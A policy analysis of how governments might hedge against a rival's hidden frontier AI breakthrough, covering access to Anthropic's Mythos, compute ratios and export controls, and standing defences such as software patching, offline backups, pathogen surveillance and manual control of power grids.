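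Some early users, such as the security company Dragos, kept the preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that the US government restored access for "certain trusted partners" two weeks later. It afterwards lifted the controls. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first selected partners. At the rate of progress METR reports, the length of task that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months.

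European officials first tried persuasion. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Others were angrier. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said in a statement reported in SBS Star's *Mythos Export Controls?* that Washington viewed Europe as an enemy. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Fortune, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, another German member of the Parliament, wanted the EU to team up with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

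Negotiated access is cheaper than building a frontier model, and it lets a government start testing within months. But Washington can withdraw that access in an evening, as it did in June. Middle powers that built their own strong models could learn more dependably what the technology can do, though they still could not see what American or Chinese laboratories were hiding.

### How the risk looks from Beijing

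China is even less likely than Europe to get access. It also has reason to fear the agencies that have it. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

Chinese experts had complained about American secrecy before Mythos. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued that open-source AI makes problems easier to find and that big companies' lack of transparency makes people nervous. Her argument suits China, whose developers publish many of their models, but she also describes the problem accurately. To Beijing, an American company that withholds a model because it is unsafe looks much like one that withholds it for military use.

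If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese analysts would lose a way of measuring the American lead. Chinese developers would also find it harder to close that lead, because they could not train their own models on the American models' answers. The French advisory body Conseil IA Numérique thinks that laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly used this technique, called distillation, to catch up.

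### Other signs that could serve as triggers

A government that cannot wait for a release could look for indirect signs of a hidden model, such as a halt in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to tell him.

Flyorov was right, but an analyst can infer less from an AI company's silence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design and training, citing competition as one reason. Silence is normal for a company that rarely publishes. It would mean more if DeepSeek stopped publishing after years of detailed reports, though a lawsuit or a planned share sale could also be the cause.

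Unexplained attacks are more direct evidence, but they also happen for other reasons. Suppose a country averages ten serious intrusions a year that its investigators cannot explain, and a rival's hidden model would add five. If the intrusions are independent, there would be 15 or more in about 8% of years without the hidden model and about 53% of years with it. An official who initially saw a 5% chance that such a model was in use should raise that to about 25% after a year with 15 or more. On the ladder of defensive steps described earlier, that would justify emergency shifts for network defenders but not cutting essential services off from the internet. A skilled attacker would also avoid detection, so the count would miss some of the extra intrusions.

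A policy triggered by unexplained attacks can also correctly detect a hidden model but blame the wrong country. Many experts first attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to a foreign government. A state that had promised to retaliate against its usual suspect would have attacked a country that was not involved. Unexplained attacks are therefore a reasonable trigger for defensive steps at home but a poor one for punishment.

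Surprising discoveries have the opposite weakness, because the evidence is clearest when a developer wants people to see it. Anthropic announced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while a state that had found a way to break a common cipher would keep it secret. Analysts could watch for side effects, such as a rival repairing hundreds of old flaws in its own software. But those repairs would not prove that it had a frontier model, because weaker tools could account for some of them. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it first.

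A government could avoid the detection problem by using a fixed delay. Six months after learning that one of its own developers has an internal model above some threshold, it could assume that its rival has one too. American officials could learn of such a model through their testing arrangements with the leading companies. Governments without frontier developers would have to count from a public announcement, which would come later. The assumption would often be premature, so this approach would suit measures that do little harm if they begin early. The approach would also fail if the rival reached the threshold first.

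## Computing power as insurance against a rival's breakthrough

A country that misses a rival's breakthrough might still recover if it has far more compute, because it could copy the method and use it on a larger scale. This insurance does not require the country to predict the discovery, and it looks cheap because companies have already bought most of the chips for commercial reasons.

1. A better method gains more from more compute, so it would achieve even more for the side with more chips.
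2. That side can adopt the method once it learns of it.
3. It can do so before the rival's lead becomes decisive.

### Compute efficiency

The theory comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In its model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training. The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance:

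performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper hardware improves the first function and better algorithms improve the second. Together they have cut costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This progress makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, which helps the biggest spenders too (the performance effect). A small company can eventually train a model that only the largest companies could once afford, but by then those companies have better ones. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest investors, who could use their head start to build defences.

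The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. A secret breakthrough breaks this assumption, so the leader has its advantage only after it has copied the method. Pilz and colleagues discuss secret methods, but mainly ones that the biggest developers keep from smaller ones. The insurance has to work in the opposite case, when the side with fewer chips has the secret.

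### A thirtyfold breakthrough

Suppose each side's capability input is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A leader has 100 units of compute and a rival has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1. The rival then finds a better method.

| Gain in efficiency | Rival's input | Leader's input before copying | Leader's input after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 50 | 100 | 500 |
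| 10-fold | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30-fold | 300 | 100 | 3,000 |

The break-even gain is the ratio between the two sides' compute, which is 10 here. A fivefold gain therefore leaves the rival behind even if the leader never hears of the breakthrough, while a thirtyfold gain puts the rival ahead until the leader copies the method. Even a partial copy could let the leader draw level, since the rival's 300 is only three times the leader's original input.

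The danger comes before the leader can copy the rival's breakthrough. If capability input normally grew ninefold in a year, the rival's threefold lead would equal six months of ordinary progress. Before the leader caught up, the rival could break into networks and steal secrets, and the leader could not undo the theft by training a better model later.

Gains this large would be unusual. Pilz and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition every nine months. At that pace, which may differ in other fields, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years and a thirtyfold gain nearly four. The rival would have to make years of progress without others matching it.

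### The gap between the United States and China

The ratio of 10 is realistic for the United States and China, although estimates vary with what researchers count. They usually convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent value by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's.

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers can use, based on how much heat the equipment can remove. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100-equivalents,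 with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison therefore gives a fair idea of the largest training run each country could do in one place, but national totals are a better guide to how much computing power each could mobilise.

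| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of China's largest sites and the world's largest | Colossus 2 | Horinger, about 7% as much | 14 |
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Compute produced by the leading chip company in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei, less than 4% as much | About 25 |

The national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the production ratio comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen, with Huawei's output falling to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

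China's total compute is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of world AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, or roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million.

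Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude these rentals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because the country's infrastructure is opaque. If China had twice as much compute as the national shares suggest, a breakthrough of about 3.5-fold, rather than sevenfold, would be enough for it to draw level.

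### How quickly methods spread

Reasoning models are the best recent example of one company reproducing another's secret method. OpenAI announced its first in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek, which had far less compute, previewed a similar model two months later and released R1 two months after that.

Broader measurements give a similar figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on the length of task they can complete, while Epoch AI's average across many benchmarks is four months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's capability index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then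 rising to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 five points above Kimi K3.

These figures show how fast capabilities spread, which can differ from how fast methods spread, because a developer can also catch up by buying more chips or distilling another company's model. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of collecting more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, some of them for distillation, and says that one redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from real Chinese engineering gains.

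Distillation would be less useful to a leader trying to copy a hidden breakthrough. It requires access to the rival's model, which the leader would lack if the rival kept the model internal. It also transfers the model's skills without revealing the method that made training efficient. An American laboratory that distilled a Chinese model might match some of that model's answers but still need 30 times as much compute as its Chinese rival to train its next model.

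The remaining routes that Pilz and colleagues describe are leaks, staff who change employers and researchers who make the same discovery independently. Staff move easily between laboratories in San Francisco, but much less easily between a Chinese state project and an American company.

Independent discovery is the most promising route because many breakthroughs grow out of published work. *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces OpenAI's first reasoning model to chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. Researchers had published that technique more than two years earlier, so competitors knew where to look. More compute also lets a leader test more ideas at once. But a method with no published precursor could take much longer to rediscover, so four months is a poor estimate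 for that case. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that analysts still disagree over whether rivals can imitate breakthroughs quickly or will find catching up slower and costlier.

### How long the leader has

The leader's deadline depends on what the rival does with its head start. Suppose the rival uses its new method to speed up research and doubles its efficiency again every three months. The leader meanwhile makes no progress of its own, and eventually copies only the original breakthrough. It regains the lead if it copies the method within

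deadline = doubling time × log₂(compute ratio)

With ten times the rival's compute, the leader has 3 × log₂(10), or about ten months.

| Ratio of compute | Deadline if the rival doubles every 3 months | Deadline if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 7 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 14 | 11 months | 23 months |

The size of the original breakthrough doesn't affect the deadline, because the leader gains just as much by copying it. Extra compute extends the deadline, but only slowly. Doubling the compute ratio from 7 to 14 adds three months if the rival is moving fast. Catching the rival's later improvements as well would also extend the deadline.

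The leader's time to catch up is counted from the rival's discovery, whereas the four-month lag measured by Mozilla and Epoch is counted from a model's public release. If the rival kept its model internal for six months and the leader then took four months to reproduce the method, the leader would have it ten months after the discovery. In the fast case, the leader would then just about draw level if it had ten times the rival's compute, but would be too late if it had seven times. Its data centres would also have to survive any attack in the meantime.

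The insurance might even encourage an early attack. A rival that expects the leader to copy its method within months has a reason to use its advantage before then.

### When more compute does not help

The premise that better methods gain from more compute can also fail. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which further improvement has little practical value. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. In the example, if compute above 500 units made no difference, the leader's 3,000 units would be worth no more than 500, and its tenfold advantage over the rival's 300 would shrink to less than twofold.

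The leader could still run more copies of the model, which would be valuable for searching millions of lines of code for flaws. Extra copies help less when attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed. Protein models can also be small. Training an early version of AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Both sides can easily train a model of that size, so a tenfold advantage in compute would offer little protection.

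A breakthrough could also come from a different kind of AI. Most leading laboratories improve large language models by training them with more compute and data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who want systems that can learn from a small amount of experience. They include Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who favours loosely brain-inspired designs. If one of these designs succeeded with modest compute, the leader's huge data centres might still help, but the leader could lack the people and data to use them well.

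This possibility has worried RAND, whose *Hedging Our Bets, Revisited* examines how resilient American innovation would be if breakthroughs depended on something other than ever-larger language models. The underlying report compared 1,181 American and Chinese AI companies. According to a Chinese summary, 刘 (2026), in *美智库*, the Transformer design behind today's language models dominates in both countries, and about 20% of companies in each develop general-purpose foundation models. About 61% of the American companies sell only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese companies. The Chinese companies more often work on robots, self-driving vehicles and manufacturing.

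The similarity in model design is mildly reassuring, because an American laboratory could probably adapt a Chinese improvement to the Transformer. The difference in products is more worrying, because a breakthrough in robotics might depend on years of data from factories and vehicles, which nobody can produce quickly by adding chips. However, a single small laboratory may matter more than a hundred ordinary firms, so counting companies does not show where the best research is happening. The United States could reduce this risk by funding a few capable teams to study unfashionable methods, which would cost far less than another large data centre.

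### Finding the chips and paying for them

National totals also include computing power that a government could not use at short notice. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have promised much of it to customers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. In a crisis, officials would have to move compute from businesses that depend on it to a laboratory that could train or run the new model.

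They would not need all of it. Once the leader in the example has the rival's method, it needs only 10 of its 100 units to match a rival using all its computing power. But those 10 units must suit the task. Pilz and colleagues note that spreading one training run over more chips creates bottlenecks, and chips scattered among hundreds of sites would be especially hard to combine. Running many copies of a finished model for network defence is easier to divide between sites.

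An idle reserve equal to China's estimated two million H100-equivalents would cost a government about $158 billion, before electricity or staff, at the unit price of Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site's capital cost at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. Using Nvidia's chips would probably make the reserve cheaper. The reserve would also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a reserve equal to 10% of one quarter's sales would equal 4% of quarterly sales a year later and 1.6% after two years.

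Buying an option to use chips that are already in service would be better value than keeping a reserve idle. Electricity companies already charge some factories less in return for the right to cut their supply during shortages, and governments could pay cloud companies for a similar right. To use invented figures, if an idle reserve cost $30 billion a year and customers would accept interruptible service for a 10% discount, reserving the same capacity would cost about $3 billion a year. The government would also have to pay compensation whenever it used the option, but cloud companies would keep earning money from most of the hardware. The contracts would have to specify how soon the chips must be available and require them to be connected well enough for training.

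The government would still need an event that justifies using the option. If a public model performs far better than its apparent training compute should allow, the government could reasonably divert a small amount of computing power to researchers trying to reproduce the method. Taking control of a tenth of the country's chips should wait until the researchers have shown that the method works.

### Export controls

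American export controls are meant to keep the compute ratio high. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their real target is advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, and that semiconductors matter mainly as the means. The United States has long banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately and requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other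 countries to identify their end users. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), sellers also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion.

If China had two million H100-equivalents at home and one million rented abroad, losing the rented ones would cut its compute by a third. A Chinese breakthrough would then have to be 50% larger to overcome the American advantage. Relaxing the controls would reduce the size of the breakthrough China needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a sale of three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would raise China's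 domestic total from two million to five million H100-equivalents and make the breakthrough it needed 60% smaller.

A shortage of compute also encourages developers to use it more efficiently, as DeepSeek's workarounds for R1 suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a wider move towards open-weight models that use compute efficiently. Controls could therefore make the breakthrough they are meant to guard against more likely. In the example, halving the rival's compute from 10 units to 5 raises the efficiency gain it needs to break even from 10-fold to 20-fold. Before any copying, the policy would backfire only if the shortage led the rival to a gain more than twice as large as it would otherwise have found.

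That seems a lot to expect from scarcity alone, since American companies spend so much on compute that they also have strong reasons to economise. R1 is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with plenty of chips. The controls could do more harm by making Chinese developers more secretive. These developers currently publish many of their models and methods, so American researchers can copy them. If Beijing responded to tighter controls by stopping publication, the United States would have a larger advantage in compute but would take longer to learn how to use it to respond to a Chinese breakthrough.

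### Countries with less compute

This insurance is available mainly to the United States. In the example, if an American laboratory made a thirtyfold breakthrough, its input would rise to 3,000, while China's would reach only 300 even if it copied the method perfectly. China would gain new capabilities but still have only a tenth of the American input. The United States and China together account for about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, so every other country is in an even weaker position. Smaller countries could pool chips or negotiate guaranteed access to an ally's, though Washington's treatment of Mythos shows how quickly an ally can suspend access.

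To the Chinese government, the American reserve also looks more like a way to turn Chinese discoveries into American advantages than like insurance. Any method that both sides have does ten times as much for the side with ten times as many chips. If the Chinese government accepted this argument, it would have good reason to keep its best methods secret, even if Chinese companies could make more money by publishing them.

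## Defences that work whether or not a warning comes

Spare computing power might let a country catch up with a rival's breakthrough, but its hospitals, power stations and computer networks would have to keep working in the months before it caught up. Standing defence is protection a country keeps in place whether or not anyone has seen a threat. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during an attack and to recover afterwards.

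Defences that don't depend on a warning can prevent an attack, limit its damage or speed up recovery. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes between avoiding harm, defending against it and remedying it. Planning a recovery takes less guesswork about the form of an attack than preventing one does, because planners mostly need to know which services are essential.

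| Area | Preventing an attack | Limiting the damage | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Patches, memory-safe software | Separated networks, narrow permissions | Isolated backups |
| Biology | Screening of DNA orders | Early detection, protective equipment | Broad drugs, fast vaccine production |
| Essential services | Control systems with no internet link | Manual operation, separate communications | Spare parts |

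### Repairing software

Attackers can use a software flaw until somebody finds it, the developers write a fix (a patch), and everyone who runs the software installs it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than writing or installing patches.

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, which began in April 2026. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August the company began offering Mythos 5 scans to customers of its code-checking service. These customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

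Companies repairing their own code have moved fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Progress has been slower in open-source software, which runs much of the internet and often depends on volunteer maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

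| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched reports tripled between the two dates, even though the share patched doubled. Over that period, maintainers received about 149 reports and patched about 23 flaws a week. Some of the backlog may be harmless, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that they may include false alarms.

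In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws on their lists, so this average probably leaves out the slow cases. The main shortage is of people to review and fix flaws. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

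VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference between this count and the higher count of 629 to definitions. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of protection.

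VulnCheck has a stronger case about wasted effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the roughly 17% that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates. VulnCheck also doubts the danger because it found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But the low number could also mean that patches arrived in time or that nobody noticed the attacks.

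In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The company's ledger partly addresses his complaint by listing a hash for each finding. The hash is a short code calculated from the full description, so outsiders can later use it to confirm that nobody changed the description, though not that the flaw is real.

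The unrepaired findings are a hazard too. Nearly 33,000 candidate vulnerabilities had not gone to maintainers by November, and a thief who stole the list would have a long time to exploit them before they were fixed. Beijing could also see the list as an American arsenal, especially as the NSA has used Mythos. The patches are more reassuring, because a repair to open-source software protects Chinese users as well as American ones.

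A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and that the median repair took 32 days.

### When an intruder gets in anyway

Patching cannot do the whole job, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. Suppose a rival's hidden model would find *k* usable flaws in a network, and defenders have already repaired each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is still open is

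P = 1 − qᵏ

If there are ten such flaws and each independently has a 90% chance of being repaired, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding a way in. Raising the chance of repair to 99% cuts this to about 10%.

Memory-safe software removes a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find them. In older programming languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the space it has set aside for data, and an attacker may be able to use the overflow to run commands. Newer languages such as Rust block most errors of this kind before the program runs. About two thirds of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic lists publicly are memory errors. Google reported in November 2025 that Rust code in its Android system had about a thousandth as many memory errors per line as its C and C++ code. It achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust, which leaves a great deal of old code in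 place. Memory-safe languages also don't protect against stolen passwords or badly designed permissions.

Engineers design other protections on the assumption that an intruder will get in. They can divide a network so that someone who breaks into the office computers cannot reach the machinery. Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in and keeping detailed activity logs, because neither depends on a particular patch arriving in time.

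Recovery depends on backups that the attacker cannot reach. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had knocked it offline. Maersk used it to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Organisations can get the same protection deliberately by keeping backups disconnected or on storage that cannot be altered for a fixed period. They also need to keep older copies, in case the intruder was already inside when they made the latest one, and to practise restoring them.

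South Korea's government had no such copy of its G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, when a fire destroyed it in September 2025. No attacker was involved, but an attack that destroyed the drive would have caused the same loss.

### Detecting and surviving a new disease

A rival might use its AI to help design a pathogen that no laboratory has seen, so a test for known diseases could miss it. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and analysts look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week.

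Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week, and one in ten million comes from the new pathogen when 1% of the population has it. The laboratory would find about 100 fragments of the pathogen a week, or about ten when 0.1% of people had it. Ten times as much sequencing would reveal the same outbreak when a tenth as many people were infected. If infections doubled every three days, officials would gain about ten days (3 × log₂(10)). These figures are invented, but real programmes have gained useful time. An American scheme that tests volunteers arriving at airports detected BA.3, a variant of the coronavirus, 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. Such a system gives tactical warning, so it would help little if a disease spread widely before causing symptoms and officials waited for patients to appear before acting.

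Protective equipment requires even less knowledge of the pathogen. An N95 respirator filters at least 95% of the test particles that are hardest to catch, and it works against an unfamiliar airborne virus as well as a known one. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once precautions cut transmission by more than

1 − 1/R

The threshold is 67% for R = 3 and about 88% for R = 8. Masks alone might reach the first but probably not the second, because people wear them badly and take them off at home. Coverage also matters, and in early 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

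Medical countermeasures take the longest. Regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut that to 100 days. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests preparing drugs that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can expand production quickly. She offers these only as a sketch, since biology is not her field. American policy has partly gone the other way. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to redesign.

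Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences is a useful barrier against amateurs. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues showed in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. But a state can make its own DNA, so screening would hardly slow a rival government.

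### Keeping essential services running

In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had staff who knew how to use them.

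In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual or older ways of working, even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. If a water company redesigns its system so that it cannot run without AI, it has nothing to fall back on when the AI fails.

Manual control doesn't help if the equipment itself is broken. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, so a utility that orders a replacement after an attack could wait nearly two and a half years. Many transformers are also made to order, and a spare of the wrong design may be useless. If utilities agreed on a few standard designs, several of them could share one reserve of spares.

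Repair crews need to talk to each other during a power failure, when their usual phones may stop working. When Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, mobile service failed in many places as backup batteries ran down, and people turned to battery-powered radios for news. Grid operators restored most of the supply by the next morning. A separate radio or satellite system with its own power would let crews keep working through a longer failure. That system must not rely on the same exchanges as the usual phones, because even a satellite phone won't work if it connects through a disabled exchange.

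### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that a dangerous skill only one laboratory has today will eventually be within reach of small groups, because any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to match. She thinks that trying to stop the spread for good would be oppressive and futile, and that society should instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the gap between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide spread. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

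Project Glasswing is a trial of this idea. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. If that is right, defenders would have until some time between August and November 2026 to prepare for openly available models with the skills of the first Mythos. By November 2, open-source maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. That has evidently not been enough time for volunteers, though it may have been for Mozilla.

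Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals who get a capability late, and a rival state may get it first. The useful length of the buffer is

buffer = date attackers can use the capability − date defenders learn of it

| Case | Defenders learn | Attackers can use it | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic laboratory is first and the skill spreads six months later | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
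| A domestic laboratory is first, but a rival secretly matches it in two months | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| A rival is first and publishes at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
| A rival is first and stays silent until victims notice an attack | Month 4 | Month 0 | −4 months |

The second case may be the most treacherous, because defenders would believe they had four more months. A negative buffer means the attacks begin before the preparations. Only protection that already exists can help then, which is the strongest reason to build it before anyone can identify the capability it must defend against.

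Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of dangerous models and forecasting capabilities better. Neither measure constrains a rival that makes the discovery itself. She accepts that very fast progress could defeat the strategy and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Generous and colleagues suggest that the American national laboratories run AI agents on military problems on a large scale, to find out what an adversary could discover with similar tools. This kind of forecasting does not require spies, and it might turn some negative buffers into positive ones. It would work best when the adversary's advance came from computing power that the laboratories could match. They would be least likely to anticipate an advance that came from a method they did not have.

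### The case for flexibility

Some military thinkers would put less effort into predicting surprises and more into recovering from them. In *On Flexibility*, Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, argues that armies depend too heavily on intelligence about future battlefields, and he compares four successful recoveries with three failures (Finkel, 2011). Marcus (2014), in a review also titled *On Flexibility*, describes the book's scale for ranking outcomes. The best outcome is to recover completely and strike back with a new challenge to the enemy. The second is to neutralise the damage, and the third is to reduce it. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

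One of the successes followed the intelligence failure of October 1973, when Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks in the first days of the war. Israeli commanders in the field quickly changed their tactics without waiting for a new doctrine from headquarters. The Soviet army in Afghanistan, which had a rigid doctrine and gave junior officers little freedom, adapted badly.

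The scale leaves out the harm done before a successful recovery. In July 1943 British bombers blinded German radar over Hamburg by dropping strips of metal foil, known as chaff. The Germans soon found ways round it, including fighters that found bombers by eye and by radar on a different wavelength, but the Hamburg raids had already killed tens of thousands of people. Defences therefore need to limit the damage from a first attack as well as allow an army to recover from surprise.

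Seven cases chosen for their outcomes cannot show how much flexibility improves the odds. Marcus would also have liked more cases from guerrilla wars. The mechanism is still plausible. For a network defender, flexibility would mean giving local staff the authority to disconnect systems, using several kinds of security software instead of one, and leaving engineers free to write a new tool when the old ones fail.

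A slower institution would struggle, according to Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, because defence planning depends on a country's own weapons programmes keeping pace with the science available to its enemies. They expect AI to disrupt that balance. A weather model built with AI reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than traditional ones. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, hardware alone would have taken about 23 years to provide that gain. A submarine meant to serve until late in the century must therefore survive scientific advances that its designers cannot foresee. Generous and colleagues would prepare a wide variety of weapons that do not all share one weakness, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

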